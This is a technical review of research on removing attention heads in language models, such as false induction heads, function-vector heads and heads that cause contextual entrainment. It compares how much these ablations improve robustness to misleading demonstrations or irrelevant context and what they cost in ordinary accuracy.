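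Only two of the 24 results for selected heads support the abstract's claim of an improvement of over 10%: 10.33% for Qwen3-0.6B and 11.12% for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. If the error bars are standard errors, 11 of the 24 results are within two standard errors of zero.

The percentages are relative, so the gains in accuracy points are smaller. Suppose one corrupted demonstration lowers Llama-3.2-3B from 83% to 67%, a loss equal to the overall average of 16 points. An 11.12% improvement would raise it to about 74.5%, recovering nearly half of the loss. If Qwen3-4B fell from 99% to 83%, a 1.94% improvement would recover 1.6 of the 16 points, or about a dozen answers in 720 comparisons. Three of Qwen3-4B's six results are identical, including their error bars, which also suggests that few answers changed.

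Still, the choice of heads clearly matters. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 cases when selected heads were removed and fell in all 12 when random ones were. The 24 results are not independent, because the sets overlap and come from the same four models, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them. With ten heads removed, even Qwen3-4B did about 6 percentage points better when the heads were selected than when they were random. A user would care more about the difference from the intact model, which is only 2%.

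Removing more heads did not reliably help more. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads had no effect, removing eight had the largest effect in the table, and removing ten had a smaller one. Picking the best of six settings after seeing the results overstates the benefit, and the two largest gains were picked this way. Those gains also occurred in the two models that did worst with four correct demonstrations.

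### Do the same heads matter in both tasks?

In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads for Operator Induction were also among the top 20 for Fake Word Inference. The two tasks shared 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that vulnerability heads are more task-specific. Both overlaps are well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

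Jiao and colleagues also tested Operator Induction after removing the ten heads most susceptible on Fake Word Inference. Accuracy on corrupted prompts rose by an average of 3.80% across the models, compared with 3.2% after removing the ten heads selected on Operator Induction itself. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on fitting the choice of heads to the test questions. Without figures for each model, however, the average gain could come mostly from Qwen3-0.6B, as it does with the heads selected on Operator Induction.

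Removing vulnerability heads also reduced the variance of the damage across positions by 12 to 23%, depending on the model and the number of heads. Part of this drop may only reflect smaller damage overall. If the damage shrank by a tenth at every position, the variance would fall by 19%, but the relative differences between positions would stay the same. There is also no random-head control for this measure.

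### Two phases or one late stage

Jiao and colleagues propose that models handle a conflict in two phases. Early and middle layers create the conflict by encoding both rules, and late layers resolve it, sometimes wrongly. To support this, they trained probes to detect each operation in the residual stream. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both operations, most clearly between layers 5 and 20. The logit lens showed both only in late layers. At the last layer they list, the right operation had a probability of 0.53 with clean demonstrations. With one corrupted demonstration, the right operation had 0.39 and the wrong one had 0.22.

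The probes are weak evidence of a conflict. Jiao and colleagues trained them to recognise whether an operation occurs in any of the four demonstrations, even just one. A positive reading therefore shows that the model represents the content of the corrupted line, but not that it represents it as a possible rule for the query. The link between the phases has better support, because removing vulnerability heads lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than removing random heads did.

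For prompts in which every label is false, Halawi and colleagues described a single late stage, after the critical layers. The two accounts differ partly because Halawi and colleagues relied on the logit lens, which can miss information that probes detect. GPT-J may therefore also take in the false labels earlier.

An experiment by Gao and Gao supports the view that a single wrong demonstration affects the answer in two steps, one early and one late. They replaced the sentence in one of six demonstrations with a sentence of the opposite class, which made that demonstration's label wrong. In Qwen3-4B, this moved the answer 2.87 nats towards the wrong label. Most of the change came through the class that middle-layer heads had stored at the label. In another experiment, the outputs of twenty of the upper-layer heads that read these stored classes carried about 60% of the change. The same heads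 also retrieve correct labels, so heads that seem to create a conflict may just be reading the prompt.

Unlike the demonstrations in Operator Induction, which contradict each other, permuted-label demonstrations agree with each other but contradict what the model learned in training. Stopping the model early can recover some right answers with permuted labels, but in Operator Induction there is no earlier answer to recover, since the logit lens finds no confident prediction before the late layers.

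### Accuracy without a corrupted example

For prompts with correct demonstrations, Jiao and colleagues report the accuracy of the intact models but not of the models with heads removed. Their results therefore don't show whether removing the heads lowers accuracy on these prompts.

The corrupted prompts give some indirect evidence about accuracy on clean prompts, because most of their demonstrations are correct. If removing the heads had destroyed a model's ability to learn from examples, accuracy on the corrupted prompts would have collapsed instead of rising. But a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Even if Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 83% to 84.6% with one corrupted demonstration, its accuracy with four correct ones could still have dropped from 99% to 90%.

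Removing the selected heads could plausibly lower accuracy on clean prompts, because removing ten random heads lowered every model's accuracy on corrupted prompts by 4 to 5%, and the selected heads may well do some of the same general work. But if the selected heads just work badly, removing them could raise accuracy on clean prompts too. Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing false induction heads, or the related heads they found for shifted sums, may harm useful abilities, since the shifted-sum heads also help models solve ciphers and add in base 8.

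## What removal costs when the task must be learned from the examples

A model can tell whether most film reviews are positive or negative without examples, so its accuracy on that task cannot fall far when it stops learning from examples. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost everything it gained from eight correct examples, its accuracy would drop by 2 points on SST-2, the film-review task, but by 38 on QQP.

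GPT-J lost only one or two points with correct demonstrations when Halawi and colleagues removed five heads. Either the heads do little for learning from examples, or the examples added little in the first place. To tell which, one can express the loss as a share of the benefit. If $F$ is accuracy with correct demonstrations and $Z$ is accuracy with none, and $F'$ and $Z'$ are the same quantities after the ablation, the share of the benefit lost is

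$$\frac{(F - Z) - (F' - Z')}{F - Z} .$$

If $F$ falls from 92% to 91% while $Z$ stays at 90%, the loss is one point of accuracy but half of the benefit.

### Patterns with meaningless labels

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from two models on tasks where $Z$ is no better than guessing. Their Repetition task looks roughly like this:

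```
Q A Q A: Foo
F I O E: Bar
X H X H: Foo
M T M T:
```

The labels "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to learn from the prompt that "Foo" marks a repeating string. Two similar tasks use strings like "V D D D" (Recursion) and "X B V B X" (Centre-embedding). Others use word pairs, such as a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") or a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier"). In the two-label versions, a prompt with the query "mango shark" never includes "mango monkey" as a demonstration, so the model has to match by category, as it does with beets and tomatoes.

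Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304) by the usual test on repeated random tokens. They removed the top 1% (about 10 and 23 heads) or the top 3% (about 31 and 69) by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in three separate draws. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent, with 20 demonstrations for the four-label tasks and ten for the others.

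| Task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs 2, two labels | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 67.2 | 97.7 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
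| Word pairs 2, four labels | 81.3 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 68.6 |

Removing 1% of the heads lowered scores by up to 31.6 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a drop of about 32%. Removing 3% lowered scores by up to 39.8 points and left those on the letter tasks close to chance. InternLM2-20B's scores fell less, by 1 to 18 points with 1% of its heads removed and by 5 to 36 points with 3% removed. Removing random heads never lowered its scores by more than 6 points.

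Removing ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered scores on the word pairs with two labels by only 3 to 5 points when the prompt had ten demonstrations, but by 11 to 13 points when it had five. The remaining heads can apparently still learn an easy category rule if the prompt has enough examples.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt five of these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored strings with and without a pattern separately. Removing one induction head made little difference. Removing three (0.3% of the model's heads) or more cut accuracy by about 75 to 77 percentage points on patterned letter strings and by 53 to 63 on patterned word pairs.

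On letter strings without a pattern, however, removing three heads raised accuracy. The damaged model was evidently biased towards the "no pattern" label, and such a bias can push plain accuracy towards 50% even if the model still ranks some patterned strings above random ones. Calibrated accuracy, which Halawi and colleagues used for GPT-J, would correct for the bias and might show a smaller loss. As Doan and colleagues removed more heads, the gain faded and the outputs broke down, which calibration would not fix. Qwen2.5-7B deteriorated more gradually.

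### The same datasets with and without meaningful labels

Crosbie and Shutova also ran seven language tasks with ten demonstrations and labels that made sense, mostly "Yes" and "No". On SUBJ, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit from demonstrations, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2 it eliminated 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Like gap reductions, these percentages don't show how many points were lost. If the benefit on SST-2 was 3 points, a 113% loss is only 3.4 points.

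Ablating the induction heads lowered accuracy more with ten demonstrations than with none on every task except ETHOS, the hate-speech dataset. Ablating random heads did not produce this pattern. The induction heads therefore matter specifically for using examples, and the loss isn't just general damage to the model.

Crosbie and Shutova also replaced the meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Llama-3-8B could still do three of the tasks, SST-2, SUBJ and ETHOS, and removing 1% of its heads lowered performance on each by around 20%. The closest available comparison is the GPT-J experiment, which also removed about 1% of the heads and used SST-2 and ETHOS. With correct labels, GPT-J lost 6 points on ETHOS and nothing on SST-2. The models and ablation methods differ, but the much larger loss with meaningless labels is what we would expect if the ordinary meanings of the labels had limited GPT-J's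 losses.

The heads also differ, because Crosbie and Shutova selected heads that match identical tokens, whereas false induction heads match inputs of the same class. Yet the two kinds may overlap considerably. Crosbie and Shutova found that the highest-scoring induction head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the labels in a word-pair prompt, especially "Foo", the correct answer to that query. The pattern did not always appear, but it was clearest in later layers. A head that attends to the labels of same-class demonstrations has two of the three properties of a false induction head, and every label in this prompt was correct.

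### Heads that carry the task

A model can also use examples without copying anything from them. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it can infer that the task is to give opposites and answer "slow", which is not in the prompt. Some heads write a compact encoding of the task, called a function vector, into the residual stream. If a researcher adds this vector to the stream on a prompt without useful examples, the model may still give opposites.

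Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in ten demonstrations, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with $\bar a$, its average over intact prompts for the same task:

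$$\text{FV score} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] .$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$. If "slow" has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled examples and 0.12 with the replacement, the head's score is 0.07.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score are mostly different from the top 2% by induction score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score therefore also removes many function-vector heads, which makes it unclear which group caused the damage.

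To avoid the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors when they removed induction heads, and took the next one on the list. They did the reverse when they removed function-vector heads. They then tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either group had about the same effect. These tests replaced the heads' outputs with averages, but setting the outputs to zero or swapping in those of other heads led to the same conclusion.

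According to Yin and Steinhardt, earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that also act as function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so part of the loss they measured may have come from removing function-vector heads. The studies may also disagree because they used different tasks. Once a model knows that it should give opposites or capital cities, it can recall the answers from training, but it has to learn from the examples whether "grape shark" is "Foo". Pure copying heads could therefore be essential for arbitrary labels even if they are dispensable for opposites. Neither study tested arbitrary labels with the overlapping heads left in place.

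The exclusion method is a useful safety check before removing label-copying heads. A head that copies labels but has a low function-vector score is a better candidate for removal than one that scores high on both. Halawi and colleagues did not screen their five GPT-J heads this way, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test GPT-J, so those five heads could have either low or high function-vector scores.

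Function-vector heads may also pass on misleading context. Their output encodes which task the demonstrations show, so it must depend on the demonstrations. If every demonstration follows a wrong rule, these heads may well encode that rule. Removing them would then stop the wrong rule from being passed on, but it would also substantially impair the model's ability to learn tasks from examples.

How easily the two groups can be separated also depends on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed in three models that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot performance. The paper also tested removing only induction heads that were not function-vector heads. When a larger fraction of heads was removed, this did more harm in a model that gained layers during training, and in one that runs the same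 layers repeatedly, than in an ordinary baseline.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) divides the heads differently, into those that recognise which labels the task uses and those that move the model's internal state towards the right label. Removing the recognition heads made the model fail to recognise the task, while removing the others mainly lowered accuracy. The paper counts induction heads as a type of recognition head. If that is right, a model without them might answer with words outside the permitted labels, which calibrated accuracy cannot detect.

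### Heads that carry a changed rule

Ye and colleagues found attention heads in Gemma-2 9B that help it continue a pattern of shifted sums, such as "2+2=5". They call these function induction heads, because they carry a function (add one) from the demonstrations to the query instead of a token. Zeroing six of them made the model return to ordinary addition, as did replacing their outputs with those from an ordinary run, so the model did not need to be given the ordinary answer from outside. Removing the heads therefore helps when the user wants ordinary addition but does harm when the user wants the shift.

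Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing function induction heads or false induction heads to improve truthfulness may harm useful abilities. Their evidence is that function induction heads also contribute to two other tasks, base-8 addition and a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. They did not remove any false induction heads, so their warning about those heads relies on the similarity between the two kinds of head.

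Their base-8 results give an idea of how much there is to lose. Gemma-2 9B appears to add in base 10 first and then adjust the digits. Ye and colleagues tested sums of three kinds, 100 of each:

| Two-digit sums in base 8 | Example | Intact model correct | Six heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment needed | 60+16=76 | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits need adjusting | 13+35=50 | 16 | 0 |
| Only the last digit needs adjusting | 25+16=43 | 14 | 0 |

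Average accuracy over the three kinds falls from 41% to 33%. The model loses what little ability it had to adjust a sum. Accuracy on the cipher falls substantially but not to zero, so other heads must contribute there.

Function induction heads seem distinct from the heads that encode familiar tasks. In Llama-2 7B, Ye and colleagues found them in layers 29 to 31, whereas the ten strongest function-vector heads from earlier research were all below layer 20. Removing late heads that change an answer may therefore do little harm to familiar tasks like naming capitals. But it could hurt performance on any task whose rule departs from what the model learned in training.

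### Heads that find the right context

Copying heads also depend on other heads to direct them to the right place. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, an induction head that only matches earlier copies of "San" could copy either "Antonio" or "Francisco" when "San" appears again. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studied this problem with made-up sequences in which the same token is followed by different tokens in different blocks. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in the block "b c a" and by "b" in the block "c b a".

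Some induction heads in later layers learned to choose the right successor. To find out how, the researchers trained probes to detect, from each head's output, whether the current block was the same as the previous one. They called heads with high probe accuracy context-matching heads. Zeroing all heads with probe accuracy above 85% made the models much worse at predicting the sequences, while zeroing the same number of random heads did much less harm.

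After one of these heads was removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current token before, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block and so copied from the wrong places. An ablation can therefore cause the kind of error it is supposed to prevent if it disables a head that selects the source instead of the head that copies from it. Jiao and colleagues' vulnerability heads could include some heads that select the source, since a head that distinguishes contexts has to respond when a demonstration changes.

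### Effects on free text

A classification test ends after one label, so it cannot measure how an ablation affects longer text. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as Olsson and colleagues had done. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, even when heads in both groups were excluded. The difference between the two effects shrank in larger models. Heads that seem unnecessary for few-shot tasks may thus still help a model continue a long document.

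Evidence conflicts on how removing induction heads affects repetition. Doan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which removing them reduces repetitive output but impairs learning from examples. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the top six induction heads made the text more repetitive. A measure of repeated tokens within short stretches of text rose by 0.31, while removing six other heads lowered it by 0.02. After "The capital of India is", the intact model continued with "home", and the model without the induction heads continued with "India". The effect was largest when about four heads were removed, and it was weaker in GPT-2 medium.

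One possible explanation is that induction heads promote long loops but also help small models continue a sentence, so that without them the model repeats recent words. Whether larger models react the same way is unknown. Doan and colleagues suggest reducing repetition more precisely by switching off selected neurons, the individual units of an MLP, in the middle layers. This made Llama-3.1-8B's output less repetitive and lowered its accuracy on patterned inputs only modestly. Switching off similar neurons in the last layers lowered that accuracy by up to 60%.

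### A separate group, or ordinary heads on a bad prompt

False induction heads might be a small group that mostly does harm. They might instead be the heads a model uses to follow any examples, but observed on prompts where the examples are wrong. GPT-J's results on familiar tasks fit both explanations, so tasks that a model has to learn from its prompt give better evidence.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that some heads lower accuracy even when every demonstration is correct. Three Pythia models saw four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B, and had to infer the rule, for instance that A means a sum above 7. Wang sorted heads by their causal effect on the right answer into writers, which support it, and cancellers, which suppress it. On 500 new prompts per setting, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six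 combinations of model and rule family, while zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

The gains are modest, and some of the models were barely above guessing. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with zeros, the largest gain was in Pythia-410M, which rose from 54.6% to 61.4% on a task with two possible answers. Replacing the outputs with averages instead changed scores by between -0.2 and +7.4 points. Still, the changes are consistent enough in direction to show that removing the right heads can help on clean prompts.

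But the prefix-matching score would probably not find the cancellers. Writers placed 34 to 52% of their attention on the demonstrations' labels, and cancellers placed 9 to 17 percentage points less. Because the score rewards attention to labels, it is more likely to pick writers, whose removal lowers accuracy when the demonstrations are correct. The cancellers were also not harmful on every task. They kept their role when Wang switched between the two families of number rules, but one group supported the right answer when the task was to give antonyms.

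*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests that a model's training may affect whether heads that copy single tokens can be removed without harming other tasks. It distinguishes these heads from heads that copy concepts, such as the meaning of a word that the model then translates. Removing the token-copying heads left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact in three of the four models tested, but damaged them in Pythia. The paper suggests that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept-copying heads also impaired the copying of nonsense tokens, so the separation was incomplete there too.

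False induction heads match by class, so they may have more in common with heads that handle abstract rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identified three types of heads that together infer rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. In the control condition, the probability reached zero only after nearly all of the model's heads were removed.

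These abstract induction heads also overlap with function-vector heads much more than literal copying heads do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between abstract induction heads and function-vector heads. In its own experiment, adding a function vector to Gemma 2-2B raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% without any demonstrations. Also zeroing nine heads that fetch the token the rule calls for reduced accuracy to 13%. The model had the right rule but could rarely produce the answer. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that pure induction heads are dispensable may therefore not extend to heads that match by class or apply a rule.

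Removing heads can also do little harm because backup heads still do the same work. In GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of in-context copying, while a group of 30 heads that included them accounted for 94.7%. Disabling random groups destroyed a median of 1.9%. Most of the other 25 heads seemed to have almost no effect when tested individually. A model with such backups could still copy correct labels, and presumably false ones too, after losing five heads. In GPT-J, however, the ablation of all the late heads suggests that any such backups are outside the late layers.

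On balance, the results with arbitrary labels favour the view that false induction heads are ordinary heads that a model uses to follow examples. Removing them may still be worthwhile when the model already knows the task, since following the examples then adds little. A direct test would be to remove GPT-J's five heads on the same datasets, with correct demonstrations but meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". Accuracy should again fall by only a point or two if the heads form a separate harmful group, but the loss should be closer to the 20% in Llama-3-8B if the model uses them to follow any examples.

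## Heads that repeat irrelevant text from the prompt

A language model can usually complete the second sentence of this prompt without help from the first:

```
The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is
```

The first sentence is true but irrelevant to the second, yet it makes the model more likely to continue with "Tokyo". In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even one chosen at random.

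### What a repeated word gains

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on facts from 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours. They put another fact of the same kind, a fact of a different kind, or a single random word before each question. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with and without the added context.

| Context | Logit of the context's word | Its probability (%) | Probability of the right answer (%) |
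|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.48 → 3 | 39 → 47 |
| Unrelated fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 38 → 35 |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03 → 0.35 | 38 → 34 |

The repeated word gains 4 to 5 logits in every case but usually remains very unlikely. A related fact also makes the right answer more likely, presumably because it shows what kind of answer is expected. When the model was asked what language people speak in Argentina, its top answers included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian they included "Spanish". Because the same sentence can both distract and help, an ideal ablation would remove only the distraction.

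The random words distinguish entrainment from ordinary induction. In the example about Japan and China, "is" appears twice and "Tokyo" follows the first "is", so an induction head could promote "Tokyo" by matching "is". A lone random word at the start of a prompt doesn't follow a repeated word, yet its logit still rises. However, the searches for the responsible heads used related facts, so the heads they found may include ordinary induction heads.

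False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. When the question is about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" boosts the answer "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" boosts the answer "Asia". Neither statement is about Greece. A false statement about Greece would also compete with what the model knows about the country, and researchers have studied that conflict in other heads.

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in two families of open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with 14 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. Both trends followed power laws, with exponents of opposite sign.

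### Learning which heads to switch off

Without labels in the prompt, the prefix-matching score is no help. Testing heads one at a time would miss those that matter only in combination, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far too many to try every combination. Niu and colleagues instead trained a set of switches, one for each head, while the model itself stayed fixed:

1. Each head $i$ gets a trainable score $\alpha_i$.
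2. At every training step, the program adds random noise to each score and zeroes the output of every head whose total is positive.
3. The model runs on prompts with a distractor, and the program compares the logits of the distractor and the right answer.
4. Gradient descent changes the scores so that helpful combinations of switches become more likely.

The noise makes the search try different combinations. A head with a score of 0 is off half the time, and a head with a score of 3 is off about 95% of the time.

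The fourth step has a difficulty, because gradient descent needs to know how a slight change in a switch would affect the result, and a switch that is either on or off cannot change slightly. The Gumbel-Sigmoid relaxation gets around this by computing a soft value between 0 and 1,

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha_i + g_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $g_i$ is the noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A lower temperature pushes $s_i$ closer to 0 or 1. The model runs with the rounded value, so every head is fully on or fully off, but the program computes the gradient as if it had used $s_i$.

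With $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ as the probability that head $i$ is off, $\ell$ for a logit and $|H|$ for the number of heads, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{distractor}} - \ell_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i) .$$

The last term is the sparsity penalty, which discourages switching off more heads than necessary. With $\lambda = 1$, each head switched off adds about 0.001 to the penalty, so removing a head is worthwhile if doing so widens the gap between the two logits by a thousandth of a logit. The penalty is therefore weak, but Niu and colleagues used a larger one, 0.1 logits per head, when they chose the best of 500 training epochs.

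The objective includes the logit of the right answer, so it protects heads that the model needs to recall capital cities, but not heads needed for other tasks.

### The heads for capital cities

For countries and capitals, the search found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows their effect on held-out prompts. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the distractor's.

| | Intact, no context | Intact, distractor | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, distractor |
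|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

For this relation, the context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 in the intact model but by only 0.14 with the heads off. The context still helped the right answer, raising its logit by 1.72 with the heads off, compared with 1.17 in the intact model.

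Removing the heads corrected few answers because there were hardly any errors. The right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the distractor moved closer to the top but almost never reached it. The relation also covers only 24 countries.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of Nigeria after the statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow". The intact model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. Switching off the 36 heads moved them to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" does not occur in the prompt, so some of these heads probably carry information about Germany or its capital as well as copies of earlier words.

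The search also widened the margin on the other 14 relations, finding 30 heads for countries and languages and as many as 110 for products and companies. Five more searches on countries and capitals found between 60 and 96 heads each. Any two of these runs shared 32 to 55% of the heads that either had found, well above the 3 to 5% expected by chance. The overlap is still low enough to suggest that several different sets of heads can suppress the distractor. Niu and colleagues relate this to the backup components known from research on self-repair.

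### Other abilities without the 36 heads

To see what else the 36 heads did, Niu and colleagues tested the ablated model on all 15 relations without any distractor. On average, the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens 91.9% of the time, down from 93.3% before the ablation. As with GPT-J, some tasks had larger losses than the average, and accuracy on landmarks and their continents fell from 97% to 83%.

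The paper also reports how often the answer was among the top three tokens. These figures are probably wrong for the ablated model, because they are identical to its top-ten figures for every relation. If they were right, removing the heads would have raised top-three accuracy on the outside colours of fruit from 38% to 84%.

On the strictest measure, which counts only the most likely token, average accuracy fell from 56% to 55%. It fell by 17.5 points for landmarks and their countries and rose by 23 points for countries and languages. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several good answers, such as the color of apples, which can be green or red.

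Prompts with correct demonstrations test more directly whether the heads also carry useful information. The model had to unscramble words or translate them into French after one, two or five examples. Removing the heads lowered its top-token accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points, and the loss on each task was smallest with five examples. On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. These losses are small, but the model already knows how to spell and translate, so it may depend less on the examples in those tasks.

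### Whole sentences and wrong answers

A higher logit for a repeated word matters little if the word never becomes the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore studied whole sentences and also let the models answer freely. In a typical prompt, "Paris is part of France." precedes the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They measured how much more likely a model becomes to respond with the context sentence itself. For a sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and a question $q$, this sentence-level entrainment is

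$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i}) \right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a token and $c_{<i}$ stands for the sentence's earlier tokens.

Liu and Chu searched for the responsible heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Entrainment averaged 2.02 in these six models, which means the context made each token of the sentence about 7.5 times as likely.

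True but irrelevant sentences also caused many wrong answers, lowering average accuracy from 74.1% without context to 55.9%. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version. A base model may treat the prompt as text to continue rather than a question to answer, which would make it more likely to repeat text from the prompt.

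In a comparison of four model families, entrainment declined a little with model size. With statements of opinion as context, it fell from 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. With false factual statements, it rose slightly with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found that larger models ignored false claims better. The studies used different model families, and one measured a single token while the other measured a whole sentence, so it's unclear whether their results conflict.

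### Building clean performance into the search

Liu and Chu also used Gumbel-Sigmoid switches but changed the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{softplus}(\bar L_c - \bar L_r) + \alpha\, \text{KL}(P_{\text{nm}} \,\|\, P_{\text{m}}) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_i p_i .$$

Here $\bar L_c$ is the mean log-probability per token of the context sentence, $\bar L_r$ is the same mean for the model's answer without context, and $p_i$ is the probability that head $i$ is off. The function $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ is steep when the context sentence is far more likely than the model's own answer, and nearly flat when it is far less likely. Suppressing the sentence further therefore improves the objective little once the model prefers its own answer, whereas Niu and colleagues' objective always rewards a wider margin.

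The middle term compares next-token probabilities before masking, $P_{\text{nm}}$, and after masking, $P_{\text{m}}$, on a prompt without context. It grows as the two diverge, so it penalizes masking heads that matter on clean prompts.

Liu and Chu trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations. For each model, they then built a shared set of the heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks switched off, which was 2 to 4% of all heads. The table gives averages over the six models, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

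| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a distracting fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | -2.3 | +3.8 |
| Relation-specific sets | 0.05 | -6.8 | +1.4 |
| Random heads | 2.01 | -4.1 | -1.8 |

Switching off the shared heads roughly halved entrainment. It reduced accuracy on questions without context less than switching off the same number of random heads did, so the shared heads seem to matter less than average for answering such questions. GPT-J was an exception on several datasets, where switching off its five heads reduced accuracy at least as much as switching off five random ones.

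The loss of 2.3 points comes mostly from the base models. The base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points, more than the 4.6 it lost when random heads were removed, while the instruction-tuned models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

When the prompt contained a distracting fact, switching off the shared heads raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7.9 points on five of the six models. The smallest gain was in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy with a distractor started at only 7.8%. That gain is not evidence that the shared heads were the right ones to switch off, because switching off random heads raised the model's accuracy by 2.6 points.

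The relation-specific masks removed almost all of the entrainment but recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost to the distractor. Removing entrainment is evidently not enough to restore the right answer. The masks may also damage what the model needs to find that answer, since they greatly reduce accuracy on prompts without context.

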